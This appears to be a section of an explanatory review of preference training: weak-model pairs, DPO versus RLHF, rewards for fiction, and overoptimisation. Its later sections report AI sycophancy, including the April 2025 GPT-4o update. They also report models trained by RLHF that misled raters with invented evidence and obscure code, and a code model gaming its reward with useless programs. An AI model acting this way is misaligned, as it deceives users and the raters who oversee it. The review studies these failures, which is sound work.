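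The obvious way to create a gap within a pair is to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Lee and colleagues compared this with the other three combinations of right and wrong answers, using solutions from a single 4B model. Before training, the 8B model scored about 71.1% in maths. Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised the score most, to 73.0%, and preferring one wrong answer to another raised it least, to 71.9%. Even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped. They conclude that much of what the model learns is about the quality of the working rather than the final answer.

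This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Wrong solutions are unlikely to have better working than right ones on average, so if the quality of the working was what mattered, training the model to prefer wrong solutions should have made it worse. Some of the gain may instead come from DPO itself, regardless of which solution is preferred. Geng's group ruled this out for their own pairs by reversing them, but it remains possible here.

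Lee and colleagues also had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate the reasoning in each solution. Selection worked most reliably when it favored pairs with a large difference in how well each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most gave results about as good as training on all 16,500. However, choosing pairs this way again requires a strong judge, which Geng's recipe had removed.

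A model can also learn different things from different pairs of weak models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained separate copies of an 8B model on pairs from three model families, then merged the changes from each run. The merged model gained 6.8 points on reasoning benchmarks, 2.1 more than the best single family alone. Training on all the pairs in one run worked less well than using only the best family.

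Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, raise the most serious challenge to Geng's recipe. If the same two models write every pair, any habit that distinguishes them also predicts which answer is preferred. Suppose a share p of the larger model's answers contain some feature, such as bullet points, and a share q of the smaller model's do. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when it does not separate the answers, will identify the preferred answer with

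accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the preferred answer can be identified from bullet points alone 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the new pairs have the same bias. DPO can then teach the model to use bullet points rather than to give better answers, much as it taught headings in the toy experiment.

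Curci and colleagues found that this matters in practice. They started from a 1B OLMo 2 model, which averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks. Training it on comparisons between many models' answers, judged by a language model, raised its average by 4.80 points. When a single pair of models wrote all the answers and the larger model's answer was always treated as better, the score fell by an average of 0.14 points across the pairs they tried. Drawing answers from more models while still using size to pick the better answer recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained.

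These results are hard to reconcile with Geng's, since Geng's group matched the results of the standard data on a 7B version of OLMo 2 as well as on Tülu 3. The two groups trained mostly different models and used different pairs, so the method may depend heavily on how the two models that write the answers differ. Pairs of weak answers can clearly improve a stronger model, but a difference in size between the models that write them does not guarantee an improvement.

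### Fitting a reward model first

Most of these experiments used DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. RLHF does, but its reward model can't add information about what people prefer, because it learns only from the same pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two methods lead to the same model under ideal conditions, where training is perfect and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of rewards. In practice, though, RLHF usually gives better results.

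To find out why, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both routes so that only the data differed. On the direct route, the model learned from the original human comparisons. On the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second route did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, even when the researchers cut the number of human comparisons. It also improved a model already trained directly on those comparisons, without any new human input.

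The researchers tested several explanations for why the second route does better. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, which counts against the explanation that extra data makes training easier. They favour the generation-verification gap, in which a reward model learns a fairly simple rule and so narrows the search to writing that does well under it. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size, suggesting that the rule for summaries is simple.

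If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. The researchers tried two such tasks:

- **Two-word summaries.** These are so short that writing one is hardly more complex than judging one. The second route gained only about one percentage point.
- **Matching a reference.** The score here measured how closely a summary's wording followed one that a person had written. Judging requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The second route gained nothing.

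The second result is more convincing. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve, but the matching task did have room, since more direct training still raised the score slightly.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a common extension of this explanation is wrong. A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, but it usually ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. The mistaken claim is that this happens because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

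Their argument rests on the formula for the DPO reward, β × log(p / p₀), which depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Suppose a model initially has a one in a billion chance of writing the correct answer to a problem. If β is 0.1, making that answer about 22,000 times as likely raises its reward by 1. If the probabilities of wrong answers hardly change, the correct answer now has a higher reward than the wrong ones, but the model still has only about a 1 in 45,000 chance of writing it.

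Razin and colleagues confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The DPO-style reward model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the DPO-style model produced no correct routes itself.

The researchers trace the DPO-style reward model's usual weakness to a reliance on exact wording. In one test, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, then paraphrased the responses. The separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the DPO-style one got only about 2% right because it had learned to favour certain words rather than the agreement they expressed. However, when both kinds learned from general chat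 and then judged maths and code, the DPO-style models were more accurate.

This undercuts one piece of evidence for the explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but does not refute the explanation. The paper's researchers had expected DPO-style reward models to be less accurate because they have something more complex to learn. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still be why RLHF produces better language models than DPO does. Reliance on wording could be another reason, and it fits Curci's finding that DPO picks up habits of style.

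A simple rule is useful only if the raters' comparisons follow such a rule. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that raters with different views can together produce a cycle, in which most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. No reward model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce all three preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

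## Creative writing without a right answer

A fairly simple rule seems to be enough to recognise a good summary of a Reddit post. Fiction is harder to judge, because one careful reader may love a story that another can't finish, and neither is wrong. Training can still teach a model to write stories that people prefer, but someone has to decide whose preferences to use.

### Measuring the gap in fiction

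*Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a way to train a model to write better short stories using only its own judgements. The method relies on the generation-verification gap, which the researchers define formally. Let Q be the quality of a story on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

- G is the average quality of a story that the model writes in one attempt.
- V(N) is the average quality of the story that the model picks after writing N stories for the same prompt.

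The model has a gap if V(N) − G is greater than zero for some N.

When N is 2, the researchers prove that the gap is the product of two quantities:

gap = average difference in quality between two stories × (chance of picking the better one − ½)

The chance in brackets is an average that gives more weight to pairs with larger differences. If two stories typically differ by 0.2 and the model picks the better one 75% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 0.05. The gap disappears if the model's stories all become equally good, or if the model picks no better than chance. It becomes negative if the model tends to pick the worse story, which can happen when training has taught it to exploit its judge's mistakes.

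To look for a gap, the researchers had two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, write several stories for each prompt. Each model compared every pair of its own stories and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then judged the picks against stories written in a single attempt. The picks won more than half the time even when the model chose between only two stories, and they won more often as the number of stories grew. The larger model had the larger gap at every number of stories.

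The definition does not specify what quality is, and these experiments measured it by GPT-5.2's preferences. The result therefore shows that the smaller models could partly predict those preferences. A judge with different preferences might have found a different gap or no gap.

### One criterion at a time

The training method turns this ability to choose into a reward:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
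2. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair on a single criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so a story with five wins gets 5/7, or about 0.71.
3. Training makes the stories with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.
4. Every 100 steps, the researchers add another criterion, until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally. When five are in use, the newest counts for 50% and each of the others for 12.5%.

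Comparing stories on each criterion separately makes it clearer what the model should improve. If a judge gives one overall verdict based on 13 equally important criteria, a story may win for its dialogue despite a weak plot. The researchers calculate that when two stories are closely matched, such a verdict provides only about 1/169 as much information about the plot as a comparison of the plots alone.

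Adding criteria gradually is meant to delay overoptimisation. When the researchers trained models on only one criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. The method therefore adds the next criterion at about that point.

The researchers tested the two ideas separately on the 4B model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| Training | Win rate against the starting model |
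|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start, stories scored one by one | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, stories scored one by one | 55.7% |
| Whole rubric from the start, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% |

Most of the gain on this test came from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with comparisons. The full method kept improving past 1,000 steps, while scoring against a fixed rubric stalled within a few hundred. Fixed-rubric scoring also sometimes produced stories with strings of stray symbols mid-sentence. The order of the criteria mattered little, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

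People also preferred the trained model's stories. Three professional raters each compared 500 pairs and chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, which is fairly high for fiction.

However, the losing stories came from the same 4B model before this training, not from good human writers. The result shows that a small model can improve by using its own judgement, but not that it surpassed any person. The trained model didn't catch up with larger models either. It won 40% of its comparisons with the untrained 8B model and 28% with the untrained 14B model, up from 12% and 2% before training.

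Nobody compared stories during training, but people's taste still shaped the reward through the rubric. One criterion is "show, don't tell", and others favour subtle themes and unresolved mystery over explicit morals. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites the critic Mark McGurl, who describes "show, don't tell" as a slogan of American creative-writing programmes in the 1940s and 1950s that later gave way to "find your voice". The method therefore rewards one school's idea of good fiction. Someone who likes fables with a clear moral would have written a different rubric.

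### AI against trained writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the most informative comparison with skilled people. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual training for literary writers in the US. Each writer chose from a list of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and wrote passages of up to 450 words in the chosen author's style. The instructions contained 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

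AI models did the same task under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. For the second, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 famous living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They split the books into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then used the passages as demonstrations for SFT, training each copy to reproduce a passage from its description.

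Readers then compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which. Some judged which was better written, and some judged which was closer in style to the author's original. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates without specialist training. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

| AI condition and question | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
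|---|---|---|
| Prompted: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted: closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author: better written | 58% | 70% |
| Trained on the author: closer in style | 74% | 80% |

The lower two rows are the study's own estimates, and the upper two are calculated from its odds ratios. These ratios are easy to misread because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. The general readers' ratio of 5.42 for writing quality therefore corresponds to choosing the AI passage 70% of the time, or about 2.3 times as often as the human one, rather than 5.42 times as often.

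When judging writing quality, MFA-trained readers rejected passages from prompted models nearly three times in four, while general readers slightly preferred them. After the models were trained on an author's books, both groups preferred the AI passages, though general readers still favoured them more than the experts did. These models date from 2024, so the experts' low opinion of prompted AI may not apply to current models.

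The study's design limits what it shows about writing in general. The writers were imitating someone else, so the test didn't measure how well they write in their own voices. The instructions supplied the events, and a 450-word passage leaves little room for plot or structure. The researchers used only one passage from each author-trained model and paired it with three human ones, so the second condition rests on 30 AI passages.

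Success with a passage may not carry over to a whole book. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* covers an informal blind test in which AI fiction outscored work by well-known fantasy writers. But it also includes the view that AI could "absolutely not" write a better book than the popular fantasy novelist Robin Hobb.

### Surpassing people by imitation

The author-trained models beat skilled writers without further training on comparisons. GPT-4o had learned from human preferences before the study, but prompted models, including GPT-4o, did badly with the expert readers. The improvement came from the additional training to imitate authors.

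A model can therefore surpass skilled people by copying more skilled people, as well as by learning from comparisons. In the chess result, by contrast, models surpassed the players they had copied. Here the models surpassed 28 other writers, but nobody tested them against the writers they had copied, such as Han Kang and Rushdie. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that readers might have recognised the originals or found them online, which would have biased their judgements.

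Imitation may have worked partly by removing habits that earlier training had introduced. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those from the author-trained models. The more strongly it flagged a prompted passage, the less often MFA-trained readers chose it, and clichés accounted for part of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to signs of AI writing.

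RLHF could be one source of such habits. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) cites research in which RLHF lowered a measure of originality by about 30%. The measure is based on how much of a text can be pieced together from snippets already on the web. If RLHF did contribute, training on what many people prefer helped produce the prose that the experts disliked, and copying good authors helped correct it.

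### Expert and lay readers

The readers in the MFA study also had to explain their choices. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and how these served the meaning.

Marco and colleagues found a similar division across five earlier collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and they grouped the readers by which features best predicted their choices. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, favored the development of themes,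 variety of expression and the emotional course of the story.

This pattern could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether AI had overtaken human writers. In one, ordinary readers preferred AI texts to canonical authors such as Shakespeare. In another, critics preferred the novelist Patricio Pron to GPT-4. But each of the five collections used only one kind of reader, so differences between the texts may account for some of the apparent difference in taste. The MFA study is stronger evidence of a real split because both groups judged the same pairs.

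However, the public may not share a single taste. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers' agreement about writing quality was 0.08 for prompted passages and 0.12 for passages from author-trained models. Among MFA-trained readers, it was 0.41 and 0.67. The low figures could reflect varied tastes or careless reading, and the study can't fully separate the two. The MFA-trained readers' agreement is easier to interpret, but their similar training may have taught them to like similar things.

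Large public tests also tend to favour AI, but by small margins. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI versions. The human passages may not have been the strongest available. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, points out that AI had selected them, and that not all of them were especially good.

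In another 2026 study, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three written by people and three by AI (*AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement (*If the stories written by AI are more in line*, Il Foglio, 2026). With only three stories on each side, a different choice of stories could easily have changed the result.

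The preference for AI was strongest when readers wrongly believed that a person had written the story. After learning that they had chosen AI passages, some of the MFA-trained writers began to say in interviews that the value of writing lies in its process and intention instead of the quality of the prose. A reward model given only the text can't take account of process or intention.

### Whose taste to reward

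A developer could build a writing reward by pooling many people's judgements. In the prompted half of the MFA study, 3 experts and 19 general readers judged each pair on each question. Pooling their judgements of quality would give the AI passages a majority of about 53%, even though the experts rejected them nearly three times in four. The general readers' preference would prevail because they outnumbered the experts, without anyone having decided that lay taste should count for more.

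Following the experts instead would make sense for a literary magazine, whose readers may want to be challenged, but less sense for a bedtime story, which should be easy to follow. Experts also have less authority in creative writing than in medicine, because a critic can't show that a reader was wrong to enjoy a book the way a doctor can show that a dose is wrong.

The developer may not always have to choose between experts and the public, since both groups preferred the author-trained models' passages to the human ones. A consensus reward covering both groups would favour those passages over the prompted ones. But it would undervalue experimental fiction that a few readers love and most dislike.

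Because these are differences of taste, a model can also give different readers different stories. Many people already use AI this way. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that more than a third of over 500,000 ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction, and that a small number of heavy users accounted for much of it. Some of them asked repeatedly for variations on the same story. A model rewarded according to each reader's choices would serve them well, but might never offer them a kind of story they hadn't thought to request.

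Another approach leaves taste out of the reward as far as possible. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained a reward model to check whether a text meets the user's requirements, such as those for content, tone, format and length. To create comparisons without raters, they removed requirements from a request and treated the answer to the shortened request as worse than the answer to the full one. Training with this reward raised a 7B model's score on a writing benchmark from 57.0 to 64.4. The user sets the standard, so experts and the public don't have to agree on one. But a story can meet every requirement and still not be worth reading.

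### Whether stories become more alike

Rewarding average taste could narrow the range of stories a model writes. Suppose a third of readers love comedy, a third love horror and a third love romance. Each reader rates their favourite genre 9 out of 10 and the other two 3, so every genre averages 5. A mild family drama that everyone rates 6 has the highest average. A model trained strongly to maximise that average would write family dramas for everyone, although each reader would much prefer their favourite genre.

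Training can also reduce variety even when readers agree. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, scoring against a fixed rubric cut the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, to 73% of its starting level. The full method kept it at 93%. Losing variety limits further improvement, because when a model writes eight nearly identical stories, there is little to choose between them.

Evidence about finished stories is mixed. *StoryScope* (2026) describes a program that used only a story's narrative choices to identify which of six sources had written it. The program scored 68.4% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 77.3% when it could also use style. This suggests that sources have recognisable habits of storytelling as well as phrasing. But a recognisable author can still write varied stories, as many novelists do.

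*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found that, contrary to the worry about sameness, AI stories were generally more varied than human stories in the same genre, based on a numerical measure of similarity between texts. The most varied AI stories came from prompts that included individual biographies and were much more complex than what most users write, so some of the variety probably came from the prompts rather than the model.

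None of these studies isolates the effect of rewarding average taste. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on everyone's pooled preferences and other copies on the preferences of separate groups of readers, then compare how varied their stories are for the same prompts.

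## When higher ratings stop meaning better answers

Training on comparisons improves a model only as long as raters prefer the better answers. Raters may prefer a worse answer because it flatters them or because they miss its mistakes. Once the reward reflects these preferences, further training can make the model more flattering or convincing, raising its ratings without improving its answers.

### The GPT-4o update

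On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. By 27 April, OpenAI had judged the model's behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

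OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

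An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If the reward is 80% main signal and 20% user ratings, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI's automatic tests found no serious problem, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

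OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over behaviour problems even when users reacted well. In a shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

Because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. The user test's failure is easier to interpret. OpenAI used users' approval both as part of the reward and to check the result, and a test like this will miss any fault that users like.

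### Why flattery earns high ratings

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied flattery in personal advice, which has no answer key. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

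The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The table shows how average ratings differed between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions.

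| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic versions more and were more willing to use them again. Training with these quality ratings as a reward would have favoured replies that made people less willing to apologise.

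Whether those replies were worse depends partly on values. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had agreed that the person was wrong, although Cheng and colleagues note that their human judgements probably reflect American norms. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was right, and some participants may have had good reasons not to apologise. The study gives better evidence that the sycophantic chatbot was less informative, since it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

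A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a model more sycophantic when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. In the simplest case, where every answer that agrees with a user's false belief has a reward d higher than every answer that corrects it, ideal training gives

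new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(d/β)

β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, d is only 0.2. But with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 93% of the time. If raters had chosen the correction 55% of the time, the same training with β at 0.1 would have reduced agreement to about 3%.

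Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several new answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the reward model has learned.

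They also suggest, without testing it, that this bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer. Someone with a mistaken belief may reward an answer for sharing it, while an independent rater is less likely to have the same belief. If they are right, thumbs-up data is especially risky because it comes from the people who asked.

### Wrong answers that convince raters

Even raters who don't want to be flattered can miss mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to exploit this. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

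Thirty-five freelancers with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer in the reading task, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. They had too few human judgements to train one for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

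| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar tasks | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly changed. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. In the programming task, the model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters much less often.

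Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward models had no way of recognising it because they didn't see the passages at all. They reran the reading task that used general chat data, with the full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although the software had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

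In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, members of Wen's group argued that the design was realistic because raters with limited time can't check a long document either, so a reward model that hasn't seen the passage is a fair stand-in for them.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The experiment is still informative about cases where a judge can't check an answer and the model can't easily find the right one. In those cases, the model can raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. Chandna's group solved the problem by restoring the passage, but no missing text would settle which answer to a contested question is right.

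### How far an imperfect judge can take a model

The effect of a judge's mistakes can be calculated in a simple case. A model writes N answers to a prompt, and a judge picks the one it scores highest. Suppose that the answers vary in quality as those of average writers do, following a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality. A correlation of 1 means the judge ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means its scores are useless. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that the expected gain in quality, measured in standard deviations, is

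expected gain = r × E(N)

where E(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. **Split quality in two.** An answer's quality equals r times the judge's score, plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the score.
2. **Pick the highest score.** With N answers, the highest score is E(N) on average.
3. **Average the remainder.** The judge's choice depends only on the scores, so the remainder of the chosen answer is zero on average. Only r × E(N) is left.

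With 16 attempts, E(N) is about 1.77, so a perfect judge would pick an answer 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 96% of average writers' answers. With r = 0.5, the expected gain is 0.88 standard deviations, which is better than about 81% of them.

The best of 100 average writers' answers is harder to match, since its expected quality is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean.

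| Judge's correlation with quality | Expected gain from 16 attempts | Attempts needed to match the best of 100 writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1.59 | about 230 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | about 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | about 2.2 million |

A correlation of 0.5 is not unusually low. In Wen's programming task, raters' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether the programs were correct, although the formula only roughly fits programs that are either right or wrong.

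The figure of 2.2 million depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model's average answer is already one standard deviation better than the average writer's, fewer than 500 attempts are enough at r = 0.5. If the model also learns to write answers as good as the ones the judge picked, another round of training can start from that level. Three rounds of 16 attempts would then raise its average by 2.65 standard deviations, beyond the best of 100 writers, if its answers stayed as varied and the judge stayed as accurate.

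The formula helps explain why judges matter, but it is also a poor predictor of how a particular real judge will perform. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's artificial programming tasks, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the quality that a perfect judge would have. In another test, a language model judging code achieved 74% with a correlation of only 0.12, because it identified the best programs well even though it scored the rest inaccurately.

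### When true quality falls

In practice, more attempts can make the chosen answer worse, which is called overoptimisation. The formula doesn't predict this when r is above zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human raters. The large model's scores counted as true quality, and smaller reward models learned from up to 90,000 of its comparisons. As the researchers optimised answers against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

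When they optimised by choosing the best of n answers, true quality followed the formula

gain = a × d − b × d²

Here d measures how far the choice has moved from the model's typical answers, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

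Random error alone can't explain the fall in quality. If a judge's mistakes were equally large for all answers, the highest-scoring ones would still be better on average, only by less than their scores suggest. A fall requires something more, such as larger mistakes among the highest-scoring answers. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary summaries that longer ones are better, which is true until the extra words become padding. Optimisation then lengthens the summaries past that point, much as the robot in the earlier experiment moved the spoon past the person's mouth.

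In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. The widely used penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not give better quality at the same distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that other settings might give a different result. DPO has the same problem, even though it does without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality, and that correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation.

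Reddy M and Karmakar observed a much steeper fall when they trained a small language model to write programs. The reward model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The programs' true score, measured by running them, rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06 as the language model began writing very short, useless programs. This was a single training run with a deliberately simple reward model, so it shows that such a fall can happen but not how common it is.

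### Improving the judge

One way developers can get better judgments is to average several raters' scores. If each rater's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and their errors are independent, the average of 13 raters has a correlation of 0.9. In the earlier example, this would reduce the attempts needed from about 2.2 million to about 230. But raters often make the same mistakes, such as favoring flattery, and averaging doesn't remove these. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the correlation can't exceed about 0.63, however many raters there are.

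Collecting more comparisons for the reward model helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K limits how far the trained model may move from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If p is 0.01 and K is large, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and 10 million allow at most 4.9σ. In the researchers' experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the gain grew at about the slow rate the theory predicts.

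These experiments also used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. Aouad and colleagues therefore measured how well a reward model learns its raters' preferences, not whether those preferences are sound. If raters like flattery, more comparisons will train the reward model to give it high scores more reliably.

AI can help raters notice what they would otherwise miss. Wen and colleagues list several methods, including splitting a task into smaller parts, writing tests for a program, criticising an answer, and having two models debate it. They add that most studies had not tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter most here. The AI can also introduce its own bias, for example by overrating fluent arguments.

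A more capable AI judge may be harder to fool. Reddy M and Karmakar had language models choose among candidate programs. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the quality of a weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of a perfect judge's. The quality of a stronger judge's choices fell only from 86% to 82%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

They also tested whether updating a reward model during training could prevent the collapse described above. Every 25 steps, they took a tenth of the model's recent programs, got new scores for them and retrained the reward model.

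| Reward | Programs' true score at the end |
|---|---|
| Reward model never updated | 0.06 |
| Reward model updated with an AI judge's scores | 0.29 |
| Reward model updated by running the programs | 0.40 |
| All programs run, no reward model | 0.46 |

Updates from an AI judge prevented much of the loss, but running the programs worked better. Each setup was tried only once, so the exact differences are uncertain. On a contested question, a developer could use an AI judge but would have no equivalent of running the program.

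Expert raters have a similar limitation. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o that users had missed, which is a good reason to listen to experts. But OpenAI chose them partly because they knew its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and their expertise in applying that standard doesn't make the standard right.

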